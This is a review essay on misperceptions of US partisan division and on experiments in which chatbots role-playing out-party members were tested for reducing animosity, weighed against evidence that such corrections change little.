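# Can conversational AI correct exaggerated perceptions of how divided partisans are?

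## What partisans get wrong about each other, and how it is measured

False polarization is the tendency to believe that two political sides are further apart than they are. In the United States, where most of the research comes from, Democrats and Republicans commonly think the other side's voters are more extreme and more hostile than those voters appear in polls. Researchers call the opposing party the out-party and its supporters out-partisans. Social scientists have tried to correct these misperceptions with survey facts, and have begun to try conversations with chatbots built on language models. Estimates of the size of the error vary a good deal with how researchers ask about it.

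### Beliefs, feelings and opinions

Studies of polarization measure what people believe about the other side, how they feel about it, and what they think about policy themselves. These can change independently, so a voter may learn that her opponents are more moderate than she thought and still dislike them as much as before.

Several measures concern beliefs. In *How the manner in which data is visualized affects and corrects (mis)perceptions*, Tartaglione and de-Wit (2024) measured false polarization by asking 6,603 British and American adults "what percentage of the two groups share the same opinion on the issue?" and comparing the answers with the true overlap. The issue was whether immigration helps the economy. A perception gap is what people estimate the out-party thinks, minus what its members report thinking. In an example from *Gut Check*, an essay by Heterodox Academy, an American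 association of academics, Democrats estimate that 50% of Republicans support white nationalism when 9% do, a gap of 41 points. Perceived issue polarization is how far apart a person believes the parties stand, rightly or wrongly. A typical item has respondents place the "average" Democrat and the "average" Republican on an 11-point scale of positions on gun control, and the distance between the two is the score.

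A metaperception is a belief about what the opposing party thinks of one's own side or would do to it. Researchers usually measure it by asking a Democrat, for example, how a typical Republican would rate Democrats from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

That 0-to-100 scale is the feeling thermometer. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* (Alam and Gill, 2024) notes that it is the main instrument for measuring affective polarization when people use it to report their own feelings. The score is warmth toward one's own party minus warmth toward the opposing party, so a Republican who gives Republicans 80 and Democrats 20 scores 60.

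Issue polarization is the distance between people's own policy opinions. Respondents to the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, rate how much they agree that immigrants are generally good for America's economy. The difference between the average Democratic and the average Republican answer measures issue polarization on that question, and respondents don't have to guess what anyone else thinks.

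### What the surveys found

The best-known figures are about who belongs to the other party. For *The Parties in our Heads* (2017), Ahler and Sood surveyed 1,000 Americans in March 2015 and asked them to type in the percentage of each party's supporters who belong to four groups associated with that party. On average, people guessed that 32% of Democrats are gay, lesbian or bisexual (about 6% are), that 39% of Democrats are union members (10.5% are), and that 38% of Republicans earn over $250,000 a year (2.2% do). A majority overestimated every one of the eight groups.

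People were wrong about their own party too. Democrats overstated the Democratic groups by 214% on average, and Republicans overstated them by 306%. For the Republican groups, Democrats' error was 515% and Republicans' was 381%. Each party's opponents made larger errors about its groups than its own members did, but much of the error was common to both sides.

Ahler and Sood report an average overestimate of 342% across the eight groups, but they divide each error by the group's true share, and the true share of high earners is tiny. That group alone supplies about three-fifths of the total, and without it the average falls to roughly 157%. *Interplay between social contact and media exposure* (2026), a study of how Americans judge racial diversity, makes the same point about neighborhoods. It contrasts a group that is 5% of the population, which leaves enormous room to guess too high, with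 one that is 40%.

Metaperceptions are more accurate than the literature's tone might suggest. In *Why partisans feel hated*, Lees, Cikara and Druckman (2024) surveyed the same Americans before and after the 2020 presidential election. Before the election, Democrats gave Republicans an average of 18.9 on the thermometer, and Republicans gave Democrats 17.8. About 59% of respondents thought the other side rated them lower than it did, but the median error was only 4 points, and the sample as a whole was not significantly off. This is partly because a true rating of 18 leaves 18 points in which to guess too low and 82 in which to guess too high, so a few guesses that are far too high can offset many that are too low. After the election, 67% guessed too low and the median error rose to 7 points, which was statistically significant. Guesses had become 1.3 points more pessimistic, but actual dislike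 had fallen by more, 3.1 points, and respondents had not noticed.

The error about democratic values is much larger. *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy* (Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies with 2,200 partisans in all. When rating how much they valued things like fraud-free elections, members of both parties averaged close to 90 out of 100. But Democrats thought the average Democrat would score 32 points above the average Republican in the first study and 39 points above in the second. Republicans thought their own side would score 40 and 41 points higher. Strong partisans were further off than weak ones. The benchmark is what people say about themselves, and it is easy to praise free elections in a survey, so some respondents may have been judging their opponents' conduct rather than their professed values.

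### Where the errors come from

One proposed cause is stereotyping by category. Ahler and Sood borrow a formula from economists, in which a trait is stereotypical of a group when it is much more common inside the group than outside it (when Pr(trait | group) / Pr(trait | everyone else) is high). This ratio can be high even if the trait is rare in the group. For example, if half of the people earning over $250,000 are Republicans, 2% of Americans earn that much, and 40% of Americans are Republicans, then the share of Republicans who earn that much is 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.4, or 2.5%. Someone who considers only the link between wealth and the party, and forgets how few people are that rich, will guess far higher.

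Experiments support the mechanism. Heterodox Academy describes one in which respondents read about "James", whose race, religion, sexuality and ideology varied at random. When his traits fitted the Democratic stereotype, people became more likely to choose "a salesman who is a Democrat" over "a salesman" to describe him, even though the first description can't be more probable, since every Democratic salesman is a salesman. In another experiment, participants who were paid to memorize what share of a group, such as high earners, belongs to the party gave the most inflated estimates of that group's share of the party. In *Measuring Perceptions of Numerical Strength of Salient and Stereotypical Groups*, Ahler and Sood gave some people ten seconds to answer and made others wait fifteen seconds first. The average overestimate was 19.7 points among those who were rushed and 15.5 among those who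 waited, so time to reflect reduced the error but left most of it.

People may also infer what ordinary voters are like from politicians and activists. In *Something Democrats and Republicans have in common*, an article for a general audience, Ahler argues that the partisans who attend rallies and appear in the news are relatively extreme, and that people mistake them for ordinary party supporters. Pasek and colleagues similarly suggest that a Democrat who watched some Republicans storm the Capitol in January 2021 had some reason to draw conclusions about Republican voters' commitment to democratic values. Their respondents made similar guesses about members of Congress and ordinary partisans, which would be expected if people infer voters' views from those of politicians, but a general dislike of the other side would produce the same similarity. The explanation fits misperceptions of party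 composition less well. Ahler and Sood checked whether respondents had party elites in mind, concluded that they probably did not, and pointed out that the guesses would be wrong for elites too.

The evidence on the third candidate, media exposure, is mixed. In Ahler and Sood's survey, the people who followed politics most closely had the most inflated guesses for seven of the eight groups. Knowledge usually rises with interest, so this is striking, although a correlation cannot show that the news caused it. Social media probably gives more extreme partisans extra reach. In *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective*, Dimant and Kimbrough (2024) summarize Twitter research finding that users prefer to amplify the more extreme members of their own side. Yet in the 2020 panel, people who posted often about politics were no worse at judging how much the other side disliked them, and those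 who increased their posting over the election became more accurate. Lees and colleagues warn against general statements about social media for this reason.

The way newspapers draw charts may also contribute to exaggerated perceptions of division. Tartaglione and de-Wit found that American respondents who saw immigration attitudes in a bar chart with a cut-off axis estimated that 44% of Democrats and Republicans agreed, about the same as people who saw no chart. Those who saw the same data with a full axis estimated 54%.

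### How much of the gap is an artifact

These measurements assume that respondents believe the numbers they give. Respondents might instead be answering expressively, giving a high figure to insult the other party. Ahler and Sood tested this by offering five cents for every guess within five points of the truth, in a survey that paid 25 cents, so a careful respondent could nearly triple her earnings. Guesses did not improve. Respondents offered the bonus put high earners at 34.9% of Republicans, compared with 31.5% among those not offered it, and the differences were not statistically significant for any of the eight groups whose size they guessed. With fewer than a hundred people in each condition, the test could have missed a small effect. How warmly people felt toward a group also barely predicted their guess of its size, which is further evidence against expressive answering.

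Paying people for accurate answers may have more effect on questions about policy. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl also paid participants for accuracy in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans’ policy attitudes*, and in some cases the payment made participants' picture of the average partisan less extreme.

Dias and colleagues' main finding is that the perceived distance between the parties depends on how the question is asked. When participants marked a single position for the "average" partisan, they placed the parties 5.7 to 6.4 points apart on abortion, border control and gun control. The distance fell to between 4.8 and 5.2 points when participants instead distributed 20 tokens along the scale to show where 20 Democrats or 20 Republicans stood. The actual distance was 3.0 to 3.7 points, so the token method removed about two-fifths of the excess. In a separate,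 demographically representative sample, the token method showed almost no average exaggeration of the out-party's position, but people underestimated the spread of opinion inside each party, including their own, by more than half. Participants tended to place the extreme tokens first, and the researchers suspect that people giving a quick single answer report whichever extreme example comes to mind.

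A more radical challenge comes from psychologists who study how people estimate quantities of any kind. *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) builds on an old laboratory result that people overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones, whether they are judging dots on a screen or letters in a string. Sensible hedging would produce this pattern. People who are unsure of a figure combine what they know with a prior, their general expectation of how large such figures are, and this pulls their estimates of extreme values toward the middle.

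In their model the mixing happens in log odds. The odds of a proportion *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The model is

log odds of the guess = γ × log odds of the truth + (1 − γ) × log odds of the prior,

where γ is the weight on the truth, between 0 and 1. A person with γ = 1 reports the truth and a person with γ = 0 reports the prior. The model assumes that her underlying information is correct, so whatever error it predicts comes from hedging alone.

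Landy and colleagues used a model of how people hedge their estimates to reanalyze two large surveys in which people had estimated the make-up of their own countries. In a 14-country Ipsos MORI poll, the typical error was 17 percentage points, but only 6 when compared with the answers a perfectly informed person would give after hedging. In the European Social Survey, which asked people in 20 countries about immigrants, the same adjustment reduced the error from 9 points to 5. People in every country in the Ipsos poll overestimated the share of immigrants, sometimes eightfold, but in most countries their estimates were lower than the model predicts for a group of that size. Xenophobia and sensational media are therefore poor explanations for the overestimates.

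The same arithmetic applies to the party figures. A prior of 50% has log odds of zero, so the second term drops out. The true share of gay, lesbian and bisexual Democrats, 6%, has log odds of −2.75, and the guess of 32% has log odds of −0.75. Dividing the guess's log odds by the true share's gives a weight on the truth of about 0.27. For Republicans earning over $250,000, the true share is 2.2%, with log odds of −3.79. Multiplying by 0.27 gives −1.02, which converts to a predicted guess of about 26%, but people guessed 38%.

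Extending the calculation to all eight groups, with the same prior and weight, gives the last column below.

| Group | True share | Average guess | Guess predicted by hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats: gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6.3% | 31.7% | 33% |
| Democrats: atheist or agnostic | 8.7% | 28.7% | 35% |
| Democrats: union members | 10.5% | 39.3% | 36% |
| Democrats: Black | 23.9% | 41.9% | 42% |
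| Republicans: earn over $250,000 | 2.2% | 38.2% | 26% |
| Republicans: 65 or older | 21.3% | 39.1% | 41% |
| Republicans: evangelical | 34.3% | 41.6% | 46% |
| Republicans: Southern | 35.7% | 40.4% | 46% |

The hedging model predicts seven of the eight guesses to within six points, without any reference to parties. For several groups, including evangelicals, people guessed lower than the model predicts, which a theory of stereotypes would not predict. The exception is the guess for high earners, which was 12 points above the model's prediction. The rich Republican is one of the oldest stereotypes in American politics, so stereotyping is the obvious candidate to explain that gap.

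Other explanations are possible. The 50% prior is an assumption, and fitting both the prior and the weight to all eight groups gives a prior of about 41% and a weight of about 0.10. The predicted guess for high earners is then 33%, which leaves only 5 points unexplained, but this fit assumes that respondents know next to nothing. The weight might also differ between questions, because people may be less sure about incomes than about race. Hedging is also not the only general mechanism. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition*, used hedging to explain why Americans overestimate minorities. In a reply, *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) cite experiments in which 45% of the faces shown were Black and participants put the figure above 50%. Hedging toward a prior of 50% or less cannot push a guess above 50% when the true figure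 is 45%, so they conclude that minorities also stand out in perception and memory. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, had already objected that people overestimate rare marbles too, so standing out need not involve any social stereotype.

The best evidence that some of the error is specific to parties comes from comparing people's guesses about the same trait in a party and in the whole country. Ahler and Sood asked participants what share of Republicans, and then what share of all Americans, earn over $250,000. The correct figure is about 2% for both groups, so if people hedged equally on both questions, their answers should be almost the same. They guessed 31.5% for Republicans and 11.4% for the country. However, the order of the questions may have widened the gap, because someone who has just called a third of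 Republicans rich may feel obliged to give a lower number for everybody else. Other surveys find large overestimates for the general population too. The polling firm YouGov found that Americans guess 30% of all adults are gay or lesbian, which is close to what people guess for Democrats, when the correct figure is 3%.

Two other results are harder to explain by hedging. When Ahler and Sood told participants each group's true share of the population, estimates for the parties did not fall. And when they asked participants to divide a party into categories adding up to 100%, people guessed too low for groups that do not fit the party's image. They guessed that 12% of Republicans are not Christian, when the true share is 19%. With four religious categories to fill, hedging should have pulled that guess up toward 25%. Only about fifty people answered for each party, but the errors were in the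 direction we would expect from stereotyping.

The dispute matters in practice because if a respondent has roughly the right impression but converts it badly into a percentage, telling her the true figure may be "essentially worthless", as Landy and colleagues put it. The percentages people give can also shift easily. In 2025, YouGov tested a short note explaining how many people make up 3% and 20% of American adults. The note lowered estimates generally, which improved the guesses for small groups and worsened those for large ones.

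Hedging explains much less of the error in guesses about hostility and democratic values. The true thermometer rating was about 18, so hedging toward the middle would make people think the other side likes them more than it does, but most erred in the opposite direction. On democratic values, hedging would lower guesses about both parties. The figures that Pasek and colleagues report imply that partisans estimated their own side's score at 87 to 90, almost exactly right, and the other side's at 46 to 57. Greater uncertainty about the other party could explain some of that difference, but not Republicans' guesses about Democrats, which fell below the midpoint of the scale in both studies.

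## The case that talking with a chatbot corrects the picture

Optimists about chatbots believe that partisans rarely discover their opponents are milder than they think because they avoid talking to them. The exaggerated picture then gives them a reason to keep away. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, make this argument and test it in five experiments with 3,960 American partisans. They propose that a chatbot speaking for the other party can supply the missing contact without the threat of a real opponent.

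### Why people don't find out for themselves

The evidence that people avoid their opponents is fairly good. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite smartphone location data showing that Thanksgiving dinners across party lines ended earlier than dinners within a party, and experiments in which both liberals and conservatives gave up money to avoid hearing opposing opinions. People also tend to overestimate how unpleasant those opinions will be to hear. *Breaking the Bubble* (Blattner and Rasocha, 2025) reports a field experiment in Brazil that paid participants well to take part in cross-party interactions, so that it could include people who would normally stay away. The paper describes a "segregation trap" in which the partisans who avoid contact are the most hostile.

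The proposed remedy draws on intergroup contact theory, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954. The theory holds that people become less prejudiced against a group when they meet its members under favorable conditions. A meta-analysis of more than 500 effects found that contact teaches people about the other group, makes them less anxious about it and increases their empathy. Of the three, learning about the group contributed least to reducing prejudice.

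Contact is hard to arrange, however. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, tried to pair Democrats with Republicans for short video calls. They invited 4,506 people, of whom 986 reached the online conversation room and 478 had a conversation. The recruiting survey did not mention the other party, so the dropouts probably had more to do with scheduling and software than with dislike of the other side.

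A chatbot is available at any hour, and nobody is there to judge the person talking to it. Hermann, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025), in *Reducing prejudice with counter-stereotypical AI*, had already proposed "synthetic" contact with AI products that contradict stereotypes about a group. Lira Luttges and colleagues, including Puntoni, tried a simpler version in which they instructed the chatbot to answer as a typical member of the out-party. They reason that if partisans' stereotypes are exaggerated, even an accurate portrayal should contradict them, so nobody needs to design the chatbot to be atypical.

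### Whether people would rather talk to a chatbot

The first study measured how much discomfort people would accept to avoid a political conversation. The researchers asked 608 partisans to choose repeatedly between talking about immigration for three minutes with a supporter of the other party and writing about their own death. About half were offered a conversation with a live human, and the rest with an AI that represented a typical opponent. The length of the writing task changed after each choice until the participant found the two options about equally bad. Participants then had to do whatever they had chosen last.

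On average, three minutes with a human seemed as bad as 9.65 minutes of contemplating death, while three minutes with the AI seemed as bad as 5.06 minutes. By the usual conventions, this is a small to medium effect (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.34).

The average is a poor guide to how most people felt, because a minority with a very strong aversion to human opponents pulled it up. The medians were nearly the same, at 3.38 minutes for a human partner and 3.00 for the AI. If American partisans resemble Brazilian ones, the people in this minority may be the ones who most need contact with opponents, but participants with stronger partisan identities did not prefer the AI any more than others did.

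Their fears may also have been misplaced. In the live conversations that followed, nobody swore at or insulted a partner. A Democrat and a Republican who talked about immigration both said they disagreed with much of their own party on it. But only people who chose a conversation over the writing task in the final choice had one, so the most reluctant people were missing.

### What ten minutes of conversation changed

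In the second study, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered six questions about green consumption, such as whether they would accept inconvenience to be more environmentally friendly. They also guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Republicans averaged 3.73 on a five-point scale, but Democrats guessed 2.16, which is below the midpoint. Republicans guessed 3.96 for Democrats, whose true average was 4.15.

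Each participant then spent ten minutes asking a chatbot how the other party thinks about environmental policy. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a short instruction to answer as an American consumer who identifies with that party. When participants guessed again, their average error had fallen from 1.19 points to 0.80 (d = 0.46). Democrats' error fell from 1.68 to 1.05 and Republicans' from 0.70 to 0.54. The chatbots' own answers to the six questions were more extreme than those of real partisans, but the researchers write that a guide only has to be "less wrong than the learner", and the Republican chatbot was closer to the truth than Democrats' first guesses.

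This is the only direct evidence in the five studies that synthetic contact makes beliefs more accurate, and it comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group. We therefore don't know how much the guesses would have improved if participants had answered the same questions twice without talking to the chatbot. Time to reflect reduced the errors in Ahler and Sood's experiment, so a second look might help by itself. Participants could also see that the researchers expected them to have learned something. It would be surprising if these effects alone removed a third of the error, but the chatbot's share of the improvement is unknown. The researchers advise more caution about the accuracy result than about the effect on warmth.

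Warmth toward the out-party rose from 29.3 to 33.7 on the feeling thermometer (d = 0.37). About half of participants became warmer, and most of the others did not change. Participants' warmth toward their own party fell by about one point, so affective polarization declined, from 53.4 to 47.2 among Democrats and from 45.1 to 39.9 among Republicans.

The third study added control groups. The researchers randomly assigned 679 Democrats to one of three ten-minute activities: interviewing a Republican chatbot about the environment while playing a nonpartisan policy researcher, debating with a chatbot about whether cats or dogs are better, or playing the arcade game Space Invaders. Afterward, those who had interviewed the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2, compared with 17.0 after the pet debate and 17.1 after the game. The two differences were almost identical (d = 0.58 and 0.59),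 so chatting or arguing politely with an AI was not enough to produce the effect.

A 12-point difference is large for a ten-minute conversation, and some of it may come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. Someone who has just interviewed a reasonable Republican and is then asked to rate Republicans on a feeling thermometer can guess the study's purpose more easily than someone who has been arguing about cats. Playing a neutral researcher may also have encouraged Democrats to set their own feelings aside for a while.

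### A real choice, and a week's delay

The fourth study is harder to explain in that way because participants had to do what they chose. After a five-minute conversation, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans chose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and writing about their own death for three minutes. The real conversation was chosen by 67% of those who had discussed immigration with an out-party chatbot, compared with 61% of those who had debated cats and dogs. That is about one additional conversation for every 17 people who discussed immigration with the chatbot.

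The effect was statistically significant overall (p = 0.025) and among Republicans, but not among Democrats, although the difference between the parties was not significant. The alternative to talking with an opponent was also deliberately unpleasant. In daily life, people can do something they enjoy instead, so the experiment does not show whether a chatbot would lead them to seek out a conversation.

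In the fifth study, 1,104 Democrats talked for five minutes with either a Republican chatbot about the environment or the cats-and-dogs chatbot. Immediately afterward, those who had talked with the Republican chatbot were 9.75 points warmer toward Republicans than the others, after adjusting for initial warmth (d = 0.46). A week later, 924 of the participants answered again, and the difference was 1.03 points (d = 0.05), which was not statistically significant.

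The researchers argue that a small effect lasted. Many ratings in the second survey were at or near zero, which violated an assumption of the planned analysis, so the researchers also compared participants' ranks. By that measure, a statistically significant effect remained, about a fifth the size of the immediate one. Combining these results with a one-week follow-up of the third study gave an effect of d = 0.12 for everyone and 0.26 for the more partisan half. However, the combined analysis was exploratory, and the fifth study's planned test of whether strong partisans retained more of the effect was not significant.

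Most of the gain in warmth disappeared within a week in all of these analyses, as usually happens after brief treatments of this kind. The researchers compare the 4.3-point gain in their second study to reversing eight years of rising animosity in national surveys, but the comparison means little for a change that may not last a week. They suggest that people could talk to a chatbot repeatedly, which is plausible, but none of the five studies tested this. The studies also didn't measure beliefs a week later, so participants might have kept a more accurate picture of Republicans after the warmth faded.

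The fourth and fifth studies also used a different prompt. In the earlier prompt, the researchers asked the chatbot to answer as a supporter of the party. In the new one, they told it to be warm, acknowledge reasonable points in the other side's view, admit its own side's mistakes, and emphasize shared values when they came up naturally. They wanted it to sound less like a pundit and to stop claiming to be human. But few partisans talk this way with a political opponent, so the new chatbot was closer to the counter-stereotypical AI that Hermann and colleagues had proposed than to a typical partisan. The choice of a real conversation and the one-week results therefore can't show that an accurate portrayal is enough.

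### Information or friendliness

If the meta-analysis of human contact is right, meeting members of another group helps mainly by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy. Lira Luttges and colleagues think synthetic contact works mainly through information instead. They had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, score all 4,012 chatbot conversations from the last four studies on four qualities, each from 1 to 5. Two concerned information (how far the chatbot contradicted stereotypes of the group it represented, and how specific it was), and the other two were empathy and friendliness.

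In the studies with control groups, the out-party chatbots scored an average of 2.83 for contradicting stereotypes, compared with 1.33 for the cats-and-dogs chatbots. One Republican chatbot told a Democrat that it wanted to protect the environment by promoting clean energy, while balancing this with jobs and growth. The two kinds of chatbot differed much less in empathy and friendliness, by 0.25 and 0.35 points.

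However, the scoring rules produce much of that contrast. They assign a 1 to any chatbot that does not represent a social group, so a chatbot that discusses only cats and dogs can hardly score higher. The out-party chatbots averaged just under 3, the score for an even mixture of content that fits the stereotype and content that contradicts it. A separate count of individual messages was more favorable, with about 46% of the out-party chatbots' messages contradicting the stereotype and only about 1.5% reinforcing it. The out-party chatbots were no more specific than the others, so they differed in the information they gave about the other party.

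The third study provides better evidence against friendliness as the cause. GPT-5.4-mini scored the pet-debating chatbot as slightly more empathic than the Republican one and about as friendly, yet only the Republican one made Democrats warmer toward Republicans. This rules out the effect of a pleasant chat in general. It doesn't rule out the effect of friendliness from a Republican, which, unlike friendliness from a chatbot discussing pets, may surprise Democrats who expect hostility and so give them new information about Republicans. In the two later studies, the out-party chatbots were both friendlier and more empathic than the control chatbots, as expected from their new prompt, so the two explanations are hard to separate there.

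Differences between participants in the second study give the theory mixed support. Democrats whose guesses improved more also tended to become warmer toward Republicans (a correlation of 0.22), and their guesses improved more when the chatbot's messages were closer in meaning to the six survey questions. Among Republicans, the correlation between improved guesses and increased warmth was −0.01. Republicans still became about 3.5 points warmer toward Democrats, so something other than a better estimate of Democrats' environmental attitudes must have caused the change. They might have learned that Democrats were more reasonable than they expected in other ways, or enjoyed the conversation.

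### What happens when humans talk

Lira Luttges and colleagues make the bold claim that talking about political disagreements makes people warmer toward their opponents when one of the speakers is an AI, but not when both are human. With an AI, they argue, people can think about the disagreement without worrying how they appear. They base this claim on a comparison of their own results with Santoro and Broockman's research on human conversations.

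In the first of Santoro and Broockman's two experiments, each pair consisted of a Democrat and a Republican, who were asked to describe their perfect day. Participants who learned beforehand that their partner supported the other party ended up 9 points warmer toward that party's voters than participants who didn't know (d = 0.34). They also came to think that the other side respected theirs more, a change in metaperception (d = 0.45). Neither effect remained three months later.

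In the second experiment, with 338 participants, the perfect-day conversation had a similar effect on warmth (d = 0.41). Other pairs discussed either what they liked about their own party or what they disliked about the opposing one, and neither conversation had a statistically significant effect on warmth. People who explained the merits of their own party felt less listened to, which may be part of the reason.

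These prompts were about the parties themselves. Santoro and Broockman chose them to ensure disagreement, because ordinary Democrats and Republicans often agree on particular issues. Participants in the chatbot studies had the easier task of learning what the other side thinks about the environment or immigration, and nobody asked them to defend their party or attack the other one. So the difference in results could come from the task as easily as from the conversation partner.

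British evidence makes this more likely. De Jong (2024), in *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, matched 582 Labour and Conservative voters for ten-minute text chats about immigration or redistribution, with no moderator. Each partner could see the other's party and position throughout. People who had finished their chat were 1.19 points more sympathetic to the other party's voters on an 11-point scale than people still waiting to talk (d = 0.43). Discussing politics can evidently bring human opponents closer too, and the effect here was close to the chatbot's immediate effect in the fifth study.

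The gain was smaller when the partners' opinions were further apart, and it may have been zero among the pairs who disagreed most. Few pairs argued for the whole ten minutes. In 49% of the discussions the partners expressed only agreement, and in another 27% they disagreed but found common ground or came to understand each other. Many participants wrote afterward that they had been wrong about the other side, which supports the optimists' account of why contact works. After two to three weeks, the increase in sympathy had mostly disappeared, but participants were still more willing to discuss politics with opponents (d = 0.21).

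De Jong also provides some evidence that human contact can reach many people. Before the Dutch election of 2021, a link to the same chat platform received more than 300,000 clicks in five weeks, although the average visit lasted three minutes and not everyone found a partner. Chatbot users never have to wait for a partner, and people who dread a human opponent may accept a chatbot. These are real advantages, but they are more modest than making political disagreement productive where humans fail.

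### When the chatbot breaks with its party

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* that could explain many of these results. They argue that a conversation changes how people see the parties when it breaks the link they expect between party and opinion. A Democrat expects a Republican to disagree with her, so she learns little when one does. She learns more when a Republican agrees with her or another Democrat disagrees, because that surprises her.

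This is difficult to test with human volunteers because party and opinion usually go together. A chatbot can be assigned any combination of the two, so Kim and colleagues used one as a research tool, not as a treatment they would recommend. They asked 1,983 American partisans to choose an issue and write their position on it. GPT-4.1 reduced each answer to one sentence, which the participant could correct. Participants rated their agreement with the sentence from 0 to 100 and guessed how Democrats and Republicans would rate it. They then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot that spoke for one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with them.

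The table compares the results with those of participants whose chatbot came from their own party and agreed with them. All figures are points on 100-point scales, and those in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Chatbot | Warmth toward out-party | Warmth toward own party | Affective polarization | Perceived issue polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-party, agrees | +4.3 | −1.0 | −5.3 | −9.6 |
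| Own party, disagrees | (+0.9) | −2.3 | −3.1 | −4.6 |
| Out-party, disagrees | +2.3 | (−0.7) | −3.0 | (−0.9) |

The agreeing opponent had the largest effects, as the theory predicts. The chatbot reduced the perceived distance between the parties on participants' chosen issue by about a fifth, from 49.5 points before the conversation. Almost all the change came from participants placing the out-party nearer to themselves.

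Talking with the disagreeing member of one's own party also reduced both kinds of polarization, but mostly by making people feel cooler toward their own side and more distant from it. A person who comes to like her own party less scores as less affectively polarized even if she feels no better about her opponents. Few people worried about partisan hostility would probably count this as a success.

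The disagreeing opponent also increased warmth, but the effect was small and not statistically significant among participants who recognized that the chatbot disagreed with them. More than a third of those who talked with this chatbot did not recognize the disagreement, perhaps because the chatbot was so polite.

All of these figures depend on the comparison group. Every participant had a political conversation with a partisan chatbot, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of hearing an opponent agree from any harm done by hearing one's own side agree. This design did make it harder for participants to guess what the researchers hoped to find. The results for Republicans are useful because the two controlled studies of warmth by Lira Luttges and colleagues included only Democrats. Hearing an opponent agree made Republicans 2.7 points warmer toward Democrats and Democrats 5.7 points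 warmer toward Republicans.

Participants' own positions did not become reliably more moderate or more extreme in any group. By contrast, in the two experiments in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), with 1,035 people in total, chatbots argued against participants' most polarized views, and those views became less polarized. That result concerns people's policy views, whereas the effects in the table concern how people see and feel about the parties.

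Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of their participants again at least four weeks after the conversation. The effects on warmth and affective polarization were no longer statistically significant. The agreeing opponent's effect on out-party warmth had fallen from 4.3 points to 0.5. Its effect on perceived distance to the out-party had fallen less, from 11.3 points to 4.6, which was significant on its own but not after correction for multiple tests. Changes in beliefs may therefore last longer than changes in feelings, though this study can't establish that. The only effect that clearly lasted was that people who had talked to a dissenting member of their own party still saw themselves as about 4 points further from their party than the comparison group did.

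The larger problem is that Kim and colleagues could measure a smaller perceived distance but couldn't tell whether it was closer to the truth. They prompted the agreeing out-party chatbot to affirm whatever the participant had written, and to open by agreeing "from the viewpoint of many" Republicans or Democrats. It would have agreed with a Democrat who wanted to ban all handguns, whatever real Republicans think of the idea. Because participants wrote their own statements, no survey showed how many out-partisans agreed with each one.

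The disagreeing chatbots, by contrast, had explicit instructions to correct misperceptions. Their prompt stated that people underestimate how much they agree with the other side, and gave the example of Republicans who accept that humans are changing the climate. Yet these chatbots had almost no effect on perceived issue polarization. Participants seem to have paid more attention to whether the chatbot agreed with them than to anything it may have said about the variety of opinion in its party.

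They did not entirely trust the agreeing opponent either, rating it on average below the midpoint for how accurately it represented its party. Compared with people whose own side had agreed with them, they trusted AI less afterward and were less satisfied with the conversation. They were also less willing to have another with the group their chatbot represented, although most partisans would probably rather talk to their own side anyway.

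A chatbot could instead draw on what members of a group have said. In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that speaks for an absent group during other people's discussions, using transcripts of sessions that only members of that group attended. If the same method were applied to political parties, a Republican chatbot that expressed agreement would be basing it on what real Republicans had said.

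## The case that correcting perceptions changes little

Most of the warmth that partisans gained from talking with chatbots disappeared within a month, and research on simpler treatments had given skeptics reason to expect this. Skeptics doubt that correcting partisans' perceptions of the other side changes much else. A partisan who learns that her opponents are milder than she thought may still dislike them. Even if she dislikes them less, she may still want her party to break democratic rules to win. Any change may also fade too quickly to matter. The evidence is stronger for some of these doubts than for others.

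### When beliefs move and attitudes do not

Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*. Between fall 2022 and fall 2023, they repeatedly surveyed a panel of 9,810 American partisans about their own attitudes and how much they thought the other party supported undemocratic practices and partisan violence. According to *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024), a summary provided by the journal, the same person's beliefs about the other party often differed by 16 to 23 percentage points from one survey to the next. Hostility toward the other party was much steadier.

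If exaggerated beliefs were a major cause of hostility, we would expect hostility to rise and fall with them. But some of the instability in reported beliefs may come from the measure. A respondent could have a settled impression that the other side is dangerous and still give a different percentage each time she is asked. That impression might be contributing to her hostility.

The researchers avoided this problem in three experiments by deliberately changing participants' beliefs. When participants with mistaken beliefs learned how few of their opponents support undemocratic practices, they revised those beliefs but supported such practices as much as before. The researchers also showed people false statistics that made the other party look worse than they had thought. Participants accepted the figures but did not become more hostile or more supportive of violence or undemocratic practices.

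Few Americans support partisan violence, so when a correction doesn't reduce that support, the reason might be only that support was already near the bottom of the scale. The experiment with false statistics is especially informative because it made the other side look worse, and support didn't rise even though it had plenty of room to. Still, people can repeat a number they have just read without absorbing what it implies, so participants' beliefs may have changed less than their answers did.

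Dias, Aarslew and colleagues also combined 12 studies of misperception corrections in a meta-analysis and found only weak effects.

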